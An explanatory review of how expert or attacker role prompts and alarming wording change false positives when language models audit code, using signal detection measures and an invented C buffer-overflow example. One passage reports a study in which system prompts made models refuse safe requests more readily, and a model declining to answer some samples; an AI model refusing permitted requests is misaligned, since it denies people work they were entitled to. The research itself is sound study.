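# False positives when language models audit code as security experts or attackers

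## Vulnerability detection as a yes-or-no judgment, and how its errors are counted

Vulnerability detection is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use. Human auditors do it by reading code. For decades, static analyzers have done part of the work by applying fixed rules or data-flow analysis to source code without running it. Large language models now do it as well. Review tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit pass proposed changes to a model and ask it to find problems. A common way to write such a request is to give the model a role, telling it that it is a security expert or that it should think like an attacker, in the hope that it will search more thoroughly.

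Asking a language model to audit code as a security expert or attacker may help it find more real vulnerabilities. It may also just make the model flag code more often, and each warning about safe code (a false positive) takes up a developer's time and makes the next warning, which may be real, easier to ignore. The figures people usually quote for such tools mix better detection with more frequent flagging, so the errors need to be counted carefully.

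In the basic test, an experimenter who knows whether a piece of code is vulnerable shows it to the model, and the model answers "vulnerable" or "safe".

### A flaw and its patch

The C code below, invented for illustration, stores a user's name.

```c
struct user {
    char name[32];
    int  is_admin;
};

void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(u->name, src, len);
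}
```

The call to `memcpy` copies `len` bytes from `src` into `name`, which has room for 32. Nothing checks that `len` is 32 or less. Suppose the name comes from a web form. A visitor who sends 36 bytes fills the field and, on most machines, overwrites the four bytes after it, where the program records whether the user is an administrator. A much longer input can crash the program. The repaired version refuses any name that does not fit:

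```c
void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    if (len > sizeof(u->name))
        return;
    memcpy(u->name, src, len);
}
```

The two new lines are the patch. NIST's *patch management*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes patches as corrections to both security and functionality problems. Many patches therefore have nothing to do with attackers, but this one fixes a security problem. The faulty function and the repaired one together form a patched pair.

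The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. If `set_name` doesn't check the length of a name, but every caller already cuts names to 32 bytes, no outsider can exploit the missing check, so the function has a bug rather than a vulnerability. A reader who sees only the function cannot tell whether the flaw is exploitable.

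The abbreviations CVE and CWE are common in this field and easy to mix up. A CVE ID, such as CVE-2017-7875, identifies one specific vulnerability. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities, issues these IDs. CWE, MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, is a list of kinds of weakness. CWE-787 covers writing data past the end, or before the beginning, of a buffer (memory set aside for data). CWE-120 is a narrower kind of CWE-787 that covers copying input into a buffer without checking the input's size. The first `set_name` is a plain case of CWE-120, but it has no CVE ID because no product contains it.

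Researchers use both systems to build tests. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced CVE records to the code changes that fixed the flaws, then extracted each function as it stood before and after the fix. They labeled the earlier version vulnerable and the later one safe, and used the CWE numbers to report results by type of flaw.

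### One request in three wordings

A neutral prompt asks whether code is safe or vulnerable without assigning a role or suggesting an answer. The first request below comes from *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, in which Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about the same code while varying the text around it. The other two are invented.

- Neutral prompt: "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable."
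- Expert role: "You are a senior security auditor with long experience of C." The neutral request follows.
- Attacker role: "Think like an attacker who wants to break into this system." The neutral request follows.

The code is the same whichever role the model is given. A role might help the model find vulnerabilities, for instance by prompting it to check lengths and permissions that it would otherwise overlook. It might also act as a hint, since a request to think like an attacker suggests that there is something to attack.

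A role can be easy to miss when it is in the system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's request and that developers often use for standing instructions. Shahriar and colleagues used the system prompt to make the model a security reviewer in every condition, including the neutral one. Their baseline is therefore neutral about how alarming the task sounds, but it still assigns a role, so finding out what a role does requires other experiments.

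### Four measures of error

| Measure | Counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | vulnerable samples that the model flags | all vulnerable samples |
| False positive rate | safe samples that the model flags | all safe samples |
| Precision | flagged samples that are really vulnerable | all flagged samples |
| False-report rate | reported findings that reviewers reject or cannot confirm | all reported findings |

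Recall and the false positive rate each concern one kind of code only, so neither depends on how much vulnerable code the sample contains. Precision does. If a share *p* of the samples is vulnerable, then

precision = (*p* × recall) ÷ [*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate]

and a model with fixed habits can look respectable on one collection of code and hopeless on another.

In an invented example, a model with a neutral prompt flags 70% of vulnerable functions and 60% of safe ones. When a role is added to the prompt, it flags 80% and 70%. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, precision hardly changes, going from 53.8% (70 of every 130 flags) to 53.3% (80 of every 150).

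Real code is rarely balanced like that. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions and that 100 of them are vulnerable, also an invented proportion. The neutral prompt yields 70 correct flags and 5,940 false ones. With the role, the model produces 80 correct flags and 6,930 false ones. The role therefore adds 10 real findings and 990 false alarms, and precision barely changes, from 1.16% to 1.14%. Someone who heard only that recall had risen by ten points would probably consider the role a success. Whether it is one depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do and on who has to read about 7,000 reports.

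Outside a test set, nobody has a list of all the safe places in the code, so the false-positive rate, the share of safe places that the tool flags, cannot be calculated. Reviewers can still measure the false-report rate, which is the share of the tool's reports that they reject or cannot confirm. With perfect reviewers, this would equal one minus precision, but real reviewers are imperfect, and some of the reports they cannot confirm may describe real flaws. The false-report rate also does not count flaws that the tool missed.

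One tool's false positive rate cannot be meaningfully compared with another's false-report rate. Under the neutral prompt, the invented model has a false positive rate of 60%. Assuming perfect reviewers, its false-report rate would be 46% on the balanced set and about 99% in the program of 10,000 functions, even though the model behaves the same way in both. A tool with a low false positive rate can also have a high false-report rate. If it flagged only 1% of the 9,900 safe functions, it would still raise 99 false alarms, so with 70 real findings more than half of its reports would be wrong.

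### Discrimination and willingness to flag

Recall and the false positive rate tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to judge a prompt. Psychologists had the same problem in studies of perception and use signal detection theory to address it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that a person who must answer yes or no compares some inner quantity, such as how loud a sound seems, with a threshold, and answers yes when the quantity exceeds it. For code, the quantity would be how suspicious a function looks. Vulnerable functions should look more suspicious on average than safe ones, but the two groups overlap, so at any threshold some vulnerable functions fall below it and some safe ones rise above it.

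Two separate things then decide the errors. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups, and better analysis of the code pushes them apart. Willingness to flag is the position of the threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises recall and the false positive rate together. To find more real flaws with fewer false alarms, a model has to reduce the overlap. The theory estimates both quantities from the two rates:

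d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the model cannot tell the two kinds of code apart. In the illustration that Stanislaw and Todorov use, a d′ of 2 goes with 93% correct detections and 31% false alarms. The value of c is 0 when the answers lean neither way, negative when they lean towards "vulnerable" and positive when they lean towards "safe". (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

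In the invented example, d′ rises from about 0.27 to 0.32, while c falls from about −0.39 to −0.68. The role makes the model much more likely to flag code as vulnerable, but hardly any better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Even the small gain in d′ may be due to chance, since with 435 samples of each kind, the standard error of each d′ would be about 0.09, well above the difference of 0.05.

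Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is no substitute for these measures. OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they saw earlier, mixed with an equal number of new ones. The first recognises 84% of the old faces but also claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. For the second, the figures are 98% and 50%. The first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both, because the second person's accuracy is lower from saying yes more readily.

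In real detectors, the two quantities can differ widely. Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models with their neutral request on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 safe counterparts from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities. The table gives the rates for four of the models, with d′ and c calculated from the formulas above.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | d′ | c |
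|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.3% | 90.8% | 50.1% | 0.03 | −1.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39.3% | 38.2% | 50.7% | 0.03 | +0.29 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 54.0% | 0.14 | +0.52 |

Llama 4 Maverick had by far the highest recall, but it also flagged nine in ten safe functions, and its d′ is indistinguishable from zero. Qwen3 Coder Next discriminated just as badly while flagging less than half as many functions. The test was harsh because each safe function is the counterpart of a vulnerable one, the models saw single functions without the rest of the program, and they had at most ten words to explain their answers. The same models might do better at telling vulnerable code from unrelated safe code.

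d′ measures discrimination alone only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers cannot test this assumption; that requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings. If the spreads differ, a shift in the criterion alone changes d′. Small changes in d′ are therefore weak evidence of a change in discrimination, even in a large sample.

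### What the evidence has to answer

Stanislaw and Todorov describe a study that applied signal detection theory to juries. Instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell the guilty from the innocent. A prompt is also an instruction, and experiments on language models outside code have mostly found the same pattern.

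In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models under eight families of system prompt and recorded which safe and unsafe requests each model refused. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, with an average criterion c of 0.30 versus 0.55. Discrimination (d′) changed less, and in different directions for different models. Partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, was 0.29 for the effect of prompt family on c and 0.08 for its effect on d′. These results rest mainly on the ten open models, because the three commercial ones responded to only 28 to 30 requests each under any one prompt.

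Telling a model how often the answer should be yes can change how readily it says yes. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts came from an AI, and the prompt stated what share of them did. In the 14 comparisons where the models were not already giving nearly the same answer to every text, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% reliably shifted the criterion every time, but d′ only three times. An attacker role could easily suggest how common vulnerabilities are, even though it doesn't state a share.

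None of this is evidence about code. Refusing a request takes different knowledge from tracing a length variable through a C function, and an expert role might lead a model to use knowledge it has but doesn't normally use. Experiments on code are needed to show whether a role changes how well a model distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code, or only how often it flags code as vulnerable.

It is also an open question whether every flag counted as a false positive is actually wrong. The patched `set_name` still accepts a name of exactly 32 bytes, which leaves no room for the zero byte that marks the end of a string in C. If another part of the program prints the name as an ordinary string, it will read past the name into adjacent memory. Flagging the patched function for this reason counts as a false positive, but the model may be right, depending on code it was not shown.

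Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on code affected by CVE-2017-7875, a flaw in which a length counter was too small for messages over 64 KB. When shown only the repaired function, the model objected that a request for more memory might fail and leave the program with no valid place to write. The objection was mistaken because a helper function shuts the program down if the request fails, but the prompt did not include that helper. The model correctly judged the unrepaired function vulnerable but named the wrong flaw, and an ordinary count of recall would still credit this as a detection. Scoring by labels alone also counts every flag on patched code as an error, without checking whether the flaw it describes is real.

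## Experiments that give the model an expert or attacker role

Role prompts are common in research on code security, but few researchers have tested what the role contributes. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a systematic review whose latest version runs to January 2026, lists 20 studies that gave a model a role when asking it to detect or fix vulnerabilities. The review reports how other techniques, such as adding examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning, changed the results, but it describes role prompting without giving any results.

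A search found only three controlled tests that gave the same model the same labelled code with and without a role. They date from 2023 and early 2024 and used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their error rates are out of date. They are still the most direct evidence on whether a role affects false positives.

### What a role might do

Language models learn from text by both experts and beginners, so a prompt that names an expert may steer the model towards what experts know. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) say roughly that a role helps by tying the model's knowledge to the task and keeping it from making things up. A role may also lead the model to make checks that it would otherwise skip.

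The argument against giving the model a role is that the role hints at the expected answer. People often hire a security auditor because they suspect a problem, and audit reports tend to be lists of problems. A model that imitates an auditor may therefore report a problem even when the code has none. An attacker role makes the hint stronger, because an attacker who finds no way in has failed.

These arguments predict different errors. If a role supplies knowledge, recall should rise while the false positive rate stays the same or falls, so d′ should rise. If it supplies only a hint, both rates should rise, c should fall and d′ should stay the same. The earlier invented model flags 70% of vulnerable functions and 60% of safe ones when it has no role. If a role raised its recall to 80% by teaching it to recognise more flaws, false positives might stay at 60%, but if the role only lowered the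 threshold, they would rise to about 72%.

### Correct answers hardly change

Ullah and colleagues built SecLLMHolmes, an automated test with 228 code samples, and ran it on eight models in October 2023. They wrote 48 of the samples by hand, took 30 from real projects, and made the other 150 by altering the hand-written ones with changes such as renamed functions. The hand-written samples cover eight kinds of weakness in C and Python, and half of them are patched. Each prompt named the weakness to look for, which is easier than an open search.

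Of the 17 prompts tried on the hand-written samples, seven gave no role, one cast the model as a helpful assistant, and nine cast it as a security expert. Most of these prompts differ in several ways, but according to their descriptions, three pairs differ only in the expert role. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 48 for the five best models, first without the role and then with it.

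| Model | Plain question | Worked examples and steps | Definition, worked examples and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat-bison (Google) | 22 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| codechat-bison (Google) | 26 → 25 | 23 → 24* | 22 → 23* |
| Code Llama 34B (Meta) | 29 → 24 | 24 → 24 | 27 → 23 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 26 → 28 | 31 → 36 | 31 → 31 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 27 → 28 | 43 → 43 | 43 → 43 |

*Out of 36, because the model declined to answer the rest.

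The role didn't change the number of correct answers in seven of the 15 comparisons, raised it in five and lowered it in three. GPT-3.5 gained the most, with five more correct answers in one comparison, and Code Llama lost five in another. Chance could easily produce differences of that size on 48 samples. Worked examples and step-by-step instructions had a far larger effect, raising GPT-4's correct answers from 27 to 43 without a role.

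With the plain question, Code Llama scored 24 under all three role prompts that came without examples, compared with 29 with no role. Half the samples were patched, so a model that calls every sample vulnerable would also score 24. With a role, Code Llama may have started calling the few patched samples it had previously judged safe vulnerable too, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

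Ullah and colleagues report that prompts with a role did slightly better overall than prompts without one, but the p-value was 0.1, which is weak evidence by the usual standards. Their comparison also favored role prompts, because they picked the best prompt of each type for each kind of weakness, and they tested ten prompts with a role but only seven without. Role prompts therefore had more chances to score well by luck.

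No prompt was best for every model. On a score that combined response rate, accuracy and sound reasoning, chat-bison did best with the security expert role, Code Llama with only the question, and GPT-4 with examples and no role. On the 30 samples from real projects, a prompt that combined the expert role with a four-step auditing method did relatively well for all five models. That prompt was not tested without the role, so the result may be due to the method.

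### False positives depend on details of the wording

Counts of correct answers don't distinguish false alarms from missed flaws. Ullah and colleagues found that most models did poorly on patched code, often flagging it as still vulnerable. However, they published errors by prompt for only two vulnerable samples and their patched versions, each run ten times.

One of these pairs concerns SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user's input run as a database command. All five models caught the vulnerable version in every run of the four prompts below, so adding a role could not improve detection. The table shows how many times out of ten each model correctly cleared the patched version.

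| Model | No role | Helpful assistant | Security expert, with the question | Security expert, no separate question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat-bison | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| codechat-bison | 10 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Code Llama 34B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Four models cleared the patched code every time when they had no role. Each flagged it in at least nine of ten runs under one of the expert prompts, though that prompt was different for GPT-4 than for the other three. Even the helpful assistant role made codechat-bison flag the code in eight runs. A role can clearly cause a false positive, but ten runs on one code sample are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

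On the other pair, a write past the end of a buffer, GPT-4 did better with a role. It missed the flaw in all ten runs without one. As a security expert with no separate question, it caught the flaw six times and cleared the patched version every time. It did equally well as a helpful assistant, so expertise is a poor explanation for the gain.

### Recall and false positives move together

Two other experiments had enough safe and vulnerable functions to measure both rates. *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT on 2,088 Java functions and 1,937 C and C++ functions. The basic prompt asked whether the program was buggy. A second prompt added an instruction to act as a vulnerability detection system, and a third kept that role but asked whether the program was correct.

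In a February 2024 workshop paper, *Exploring the Influence of Prompts in LLMs for Security-Related Tasks*, Bai, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 safe functions from projects such as the Linux kernel. They compared a basic request with several prompts that gave the model a role. In one, the system prompt described the model as an expert. Two others used the words "act as", one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message.

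The false positive rates below come from the published counts or, for Bai and colleagues, from recall, precision and the sample sizes. None of these prompts included examples.

| Code and model | Prompt | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, ChatGPT | No role, "buggy" | 93.2% | 61.6% | 1.19 | −0.89 |
| | Detection system, "buggy" | 81.7% | 39.4% | 1.17 | −0.32 |
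| | Detection system, "correct" | 45.0% | 21.6% | 0.66 | +0.46 |
| C and C++, ChatGPT | No role, "buggy" | 99.2% | 99.3% | – | – |
| | Detection system, "buggy" | 99.4% | 99.8% | – | – |
| | Detection system, "correct" | 13.6% | 15.0% | −0.06 | +1.07 |
| Vulnerable functions, GPT-3.5 | No role | 16.7% | 11.4% | 0.24 | +1.09 |
| | Expert, system prompt | 25.8% | 20.7% | 0.17 | +0.73 |
| | "Act as", system prompt | 31.5% | 52.3% | −0.54 | +0.21 |
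| | "Act as", user's message | 5.0% | 6.4% | −0.12 | +1.58 |

The table leaves out d′ and c where ChatGPT flagged nearly everything, because there they would rest on a handful of answers.

On Java, the role made ChatGPT flag fewer functions. It correctly cleared 204 more safe functions but missed 134 more vulnerable ones. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.5%, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that roles can help. But d′ barely changed, so ChatGPT had become more cautious about flagging without getting better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. The wording of the basic question may partly explain the change, because it asked about bugs, and a vulnerability detection system has reason to ignore bugs that aren't vulnerabilities.

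On C and C++, the role could hardly raise the number of functions flagged, because ChatGPT already flagged all but 14 of the 1,937 without it. With the role, it flagged all but eight. Changing "buggy" to "correct" in the question had a far larger effect, reducing the share flagged from 99.6% to 14.2%. ChatGPT could not tell vulnerable code from safe code with either wording. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it tended to guess from the keyword in the question.

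Other additions to the same role prompt did change discrimination. When Zhang and colleagues added an ordered list of the library functions that each Java function called, the false positive rate fell to 9.4% with recall at 62.2%, and d′ rose from 1.17 to 1.63. On C and C++, they had ChatGPT describe the purpose of the code before judging it. Recall was then 97.3% and the false positive rate 51.5%, for a d′ of about 1.9. This improvement is surprisingly large for a model that had flagged almost everything, and the same step did little on Java, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. Still, these results suggest that the test could detect better discrimination, and the role alone did not produce any.

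By contrast, GPT-3.5 flagged very little before it was given a role. Telling it in the system prompt that it was an expert raised both recall and false positives by nine points, roughly what we would expect from the argument against roles. d′ fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. Putting "Act as" in the system prompt raised false positives far more than recall, while putting it in the user's message lowered both.

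Whether the expert role raised or lowered flagging also depended on the rest of the prompt. When Bai and colleagues added one example of a safe function, the expert role instead lowered recall from 38.2% to 10.4% and false positives from 31.1% to 22.8%.

The numbers from Bai and colleagues should be treated with some caution. In one condition, GPT-3.5 was right only 22.9% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no test, where guessing would give about 50%. Something other than the model's judgement may have affected the counts, perhaps the study's scoring of answers in an unexpected format. A d′ of −0.54, which is also worse than chance, raises the same suspicion.

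Adding a role never raised d′ in the comparisons above, so these data do not support the claim that a role helps a model tell vulnerable code from safe code. Recall and false positives moved together, as the case against roles predicts, but about half the time they moved in the opposite direction from the one it predicts. A role changed how readily the models flagged code, and the direction of the change depended on the model, the question and even the place of the role in the prompt. These experiments tested expert or detector roles on old models, so the finding may not carry over to an attacker role or to the models of 2026.

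### Expert roles in other kinds of task

General research on roles is more recent and much larger. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. None of the tasks was code auditing, which in one way makes the benefit of roles easier to judge. A multiple-choice biology question has no answer that amounts to reporting a problem, so a role cannot improve the score just by hinting that there is something to find. If an expert role does improve the score, it has probably drawn out knowledge.

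Giving a model an expert role improved its results or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none when its role was an expert in the relevant part of the subject. As an expert in a very narrow specialty, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many. Expert roles are therefore usually harmless on these tasks and occasionally useful.

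Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour for the model, lowered performance more, by up to almost 30 percentage points. This matters for the workshop experiment because the role prompts that Bai and colleagues print call the expert Frederick, so they test the effect of the name along with that of the expertise.

Expert roles may also suit some tasks better than others. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PRISM paper (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found gains on tasks that depend on alignment (training a model to respond as people want) and losses on tasks that depend on retrieving knowledge. Code auditing requires knowledge of how a language and its libraries behave, so this result gives no reason to expect a role to improve accuracy.

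In their own experiment, Ji and colleagues used requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned the model a role. They made a copy of each request without the role but with the same task, then compared how eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the two versions. Another model graded most of the answers against checklists, and three people checked a sample of its grades.

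When given a role, seven of the eight models showed more expert depth in their answers, with gains of 1 to 20 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed practically no change. For all eight, the share of answers that obeyed instructions a program can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase, fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. Most models also made a slightly larger number of specific claims without support, such as statistics or named institutions, but this increase disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for the greater length of the answers.

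These results suggest that yes-or-no tests may miss some of a role's effects on an audit. A free-form report leaves room for extra findings, and a longer one gives the model more chances to include doubtful ones. Audit prompts also tend to contain rules about what not to report. If a role makes a model less careful about those rules too, it could add false positives that one-word answers cannot show. Ji and colleagues did not test such rules.

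### The attacker role in practice and in tests

Attacker roles are in everyday use. *Leveling Up Secure Code Reviews with Claude Code* (Luke, 2026) includes a system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that casts the model as an assistant to a red team, a group that attacks an organisation's systems with its permission. The prompt tells the model to "assume an attacker mindset" and to consider bypasses, edge cases and race conditions (flaws that depend on the timing of events). It also forbids the model to assume a vulnerability without concrete evidence in the code, and asks it to mark each conclusion as high, medium or low confidence.

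Luke, a consultant at the security firm SpecterOps, expects this kind of context and guidance to reduce false positives. But Luke still doesn't rely on Claude to find vulnerabilities unaided, because in Luke's experience that produces a long list of mostly false findings. Luke mainly uses Claude to trace how data moves through a program, and personally judges whether the code is secure. The post includes no counts and no comparison with a prompt that lacks the attacker wording. The prompt also combines an attacker role that encourages suspicion with an evidence rule that restrains it.

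A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that compares an attacker role, an expert role, a developer role and no role on identical code. Recent studies vary something other than the role, or vary the role together with other parts of the prompt. Shahriar and colleagues varied what the prompt said about who wrote the code and about the consequences of an error. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares a plain prompt with one that adds an attacker mindset, a severity scale, a table of weaknesses and advice on false positives.

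*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) comes closest to testing the attacker role. Five reviewing models missed fewer known flaws when prompted as offensive security engineers than as senior engineers doing a normal review. The offensive prompt also required them to name a specific kind of weakness before rejecting a change, so the role was not the only difference. The paper reports a false positive rate of 4.6% for one small model in the attacker role, but no matching rate for the senior engineer role. The models could therefore have missed fewer flaws because they analyzed the code better or just because they were more inclined to reject changes.

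## Experiments that change how the task is framed

A role may act as a hint that there is something to find. Framing experiments isolate that hint by keeping the code and the model's role the same and making only the wording of the request more reassuring or more alarming. These experiments are larger and more recent than the role experiments, and they provide the best causal evidence on why adversarial wording adds false positives.

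In the main experiment, Shahriar and colleagues gave the same eight models 12 altered requests about the same 435 patched pairs from PrimeVul, with the neutral request as the baseline. Since the code stayed the same, a different verdict on the same function had to come from the wording or from random variation between runs. In three repeats on a smaller sample with seven of the models, the random variation was about three percentage points.

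The altered requests came in pairs, one reassuring and one alarming. Some described the author of the code, for instance as a principal security engineer or as a newly hired junior developer. Others reported that an earlier automated check had marked the code safe or vulnerable. The remaining four framed the task itself:

- Two kept the neutral question but put a sentence about consequences before it. The reassuring sentence was about avoiding delays from false alarms, and the alarming one was about the security breach that a missed vulnerability could cause.
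- Two replaced the question. The reassuring version asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and the alarming version to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines".

### Asking for violations

The table shows the average change from the eight models' neutral results under each framing, in percentage points. The false-positive averages are calculated from each model's rates.

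| Framing | Change in recall | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "safe" verdicts prevent delays | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| Missed vulnerabilities can cause a breach | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Verify that the code follows guidelines | −3.5 | +1.6 |
| Identify potential violations | +16.1 | +19.9 |

Asking for violations led models, on average, to flag 70 more of the 435 vulnerable functions, but also to raise 86 more false alarms on the patched ones. Recall reflects only the first change, so by that measure alone asking for violations looks like a clear improvement.

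When told that false alarms cause delays, the models raised far fewer of them but also missed far more vulnerabilities. A developer who tries to reduce false positives this way may get a shorter list of findings that is no more reliable.

The next table compares the two guideline requests model by model. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate.

| Model | Neutral | Verify guidelines | Identify violations |
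|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.3% / 90.8% | 81.8% / 88.5% | 96.8% / 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.2% / 49.4% | 38.4% / 38.4% | 68.1% / 64.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% / 27.9% | 42.9% / 44.6% | 64.9% / 64.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39.3% / 38.2% | 45.1% / 44.4% | 75.5% / 74.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6% / 83.1% | 66.2% / 81.0% | 92.2% / 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.1% / 86.0% | 82.7% / 79.5% | 94.2% / 93.3% |
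| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% / 63.5% | 75.5% / 68.4% | 92.4% / 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% / 80.0% | 91.2% / 86.6% | 96.7% / 94.2% |

Asking for violations raised both rates in every model. The rates rose most for DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Coder Next, which had flagged the least. Other models' rates had little room to rise. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) likewise found that suggesting a bug adds little when a model already flags nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been slightly able to tell the two kinds of function apart, but it flagged 92% of each when asked to look for violations.

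Recall rose by 11 points for flaws that require following the program's state to detect, such as the use of memory after its release, but by only four for flaws with an obvious signature in the code. Deeper analysis could explain this difference, but so could a lower threshold for reporting flaws, because the models already caught about 91% of the obvious flaws under the neutral request and had few left to find. False positive rates for each kind of flaw would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Shahriar and colleagues report only recall.

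### Recall and false positives rise together

Shahriar and colleagues measured how much recall and the false positive rate changed between the reassuring and alarming versions in each pair of requests. Across 48 comparisons (eight models and six pairs), each extra point of recall came with an increase of 0.994 points in the false positive rate (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073), and the correlation was 0.965. Shahriar and colleagues compare the wording to a volume knob, which makes a model flag more or less without making it better at the task.

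Recall and the false positive rate moved together even when a model's answers changed in the opposite direction to the hint. When the prompt said that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged more code. Its recall rose 16 points and its false positive rate rose 20. GPT-5.2 flagged less code after the same message, and its recall fell nine points while its false positive rate fell eight.

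Precision hardly changed. It stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 when the wording concerned the author or an earlier check, and between 0.45 and 0.61 across the four framings of the task. The highest value came from Llama 3.3 after the sentence about delays, when it flagged only 11% of the vulnerable functions and 7% of the patched ones.

Compared with the neutral request, recall rose more than false positives in only 14 of the 48 cases, and never by more than 3.6 points. All 14 involved open models, and none were among the 18 cases with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

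The commercial models showed no gain from alarming wording partly because all three already flagged well over half of both the vulnerable and the safe functions under the neutral request. When most vulnerable functions are already flagged, lowering the threshold adds more safe functions than vulnerable ones, even if the model's ability to tell them apart doesn't change. The lack of a gain is therefore weaker evidence against alarming wording than it appears.

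In at least one exception to the pattern, the sentence about a breach cut Mistral Small 3's false positive rate from 83% to 70% while lowering its recall by only one point. The measure of useful shifts leaves this case out because it considers only wordings that raise recall. With 96 combinations of model and altered request, one result like this may be luck, but the test would be worth repeating.

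A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. Shahriar and colleagues read GPT-5.2's explanations for nine vulnerable functions. The model had called these functions safe under the neutral request, then vulnerable when the prompt said a principal security engineer had written them. The new verdicts were all correct, but only two of the explanations identified the real flaw. Two more were partly right and five were clearly wrong. One function could crash if its input contained duplicate attribute names, but GPT-5.2 instead warned of a pointer problem that did not exist.

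Nine verdicts from one model are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the model gave them in response to a description of the author, not a framing of the task. Still, they are a reason to doubt that each extra point of recall comes from vulnerabilities the model actually found.

### Alarm or a broader question

"Identify potential violations" is more alarming than the neutral request, and it also sets a different task. Code can break a secure coding guideline without being vulnerable, as the unpatched `set_name` does when its callers already shorten every name. A model that flags it is right about the guideline, but the flag may count as a false positive. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance and looking for violations are different tasks.

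Even the reassuring guideline request made DeepSeek V3.1 flag more of both kinds of function than the neutral request did. This suggests that mentioning guidelines in itself increases flagging.

The sentences about consequences are a cleaner test because the question after them stays the same. The reassuring sentence had a large effect, while the alarming one had almost none on average. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate vulnerability detection with the risk of a breach, so a reminder adds little. The experiment clearly shows that wording can move the threshold, but less clearly that alarm alone lowers it. The request for violations asks a broader question, which may explain some of its 20 extra points of false positives.

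### The same pattern without a role or a word limit

Every prompt used the same security-reviewer role, so the experiment measured the effect of framing but not of the role. The role may already have raised flagging rates under neutral framing, leaving less room for alarming wording to raise them further.

Besides the ten-word limit, the output rules told the models not to explain their thinking and to put the verdict before the explanation. If alarming wording helps by prompting a longer and more careful check, most models had nowhere to write that check down.

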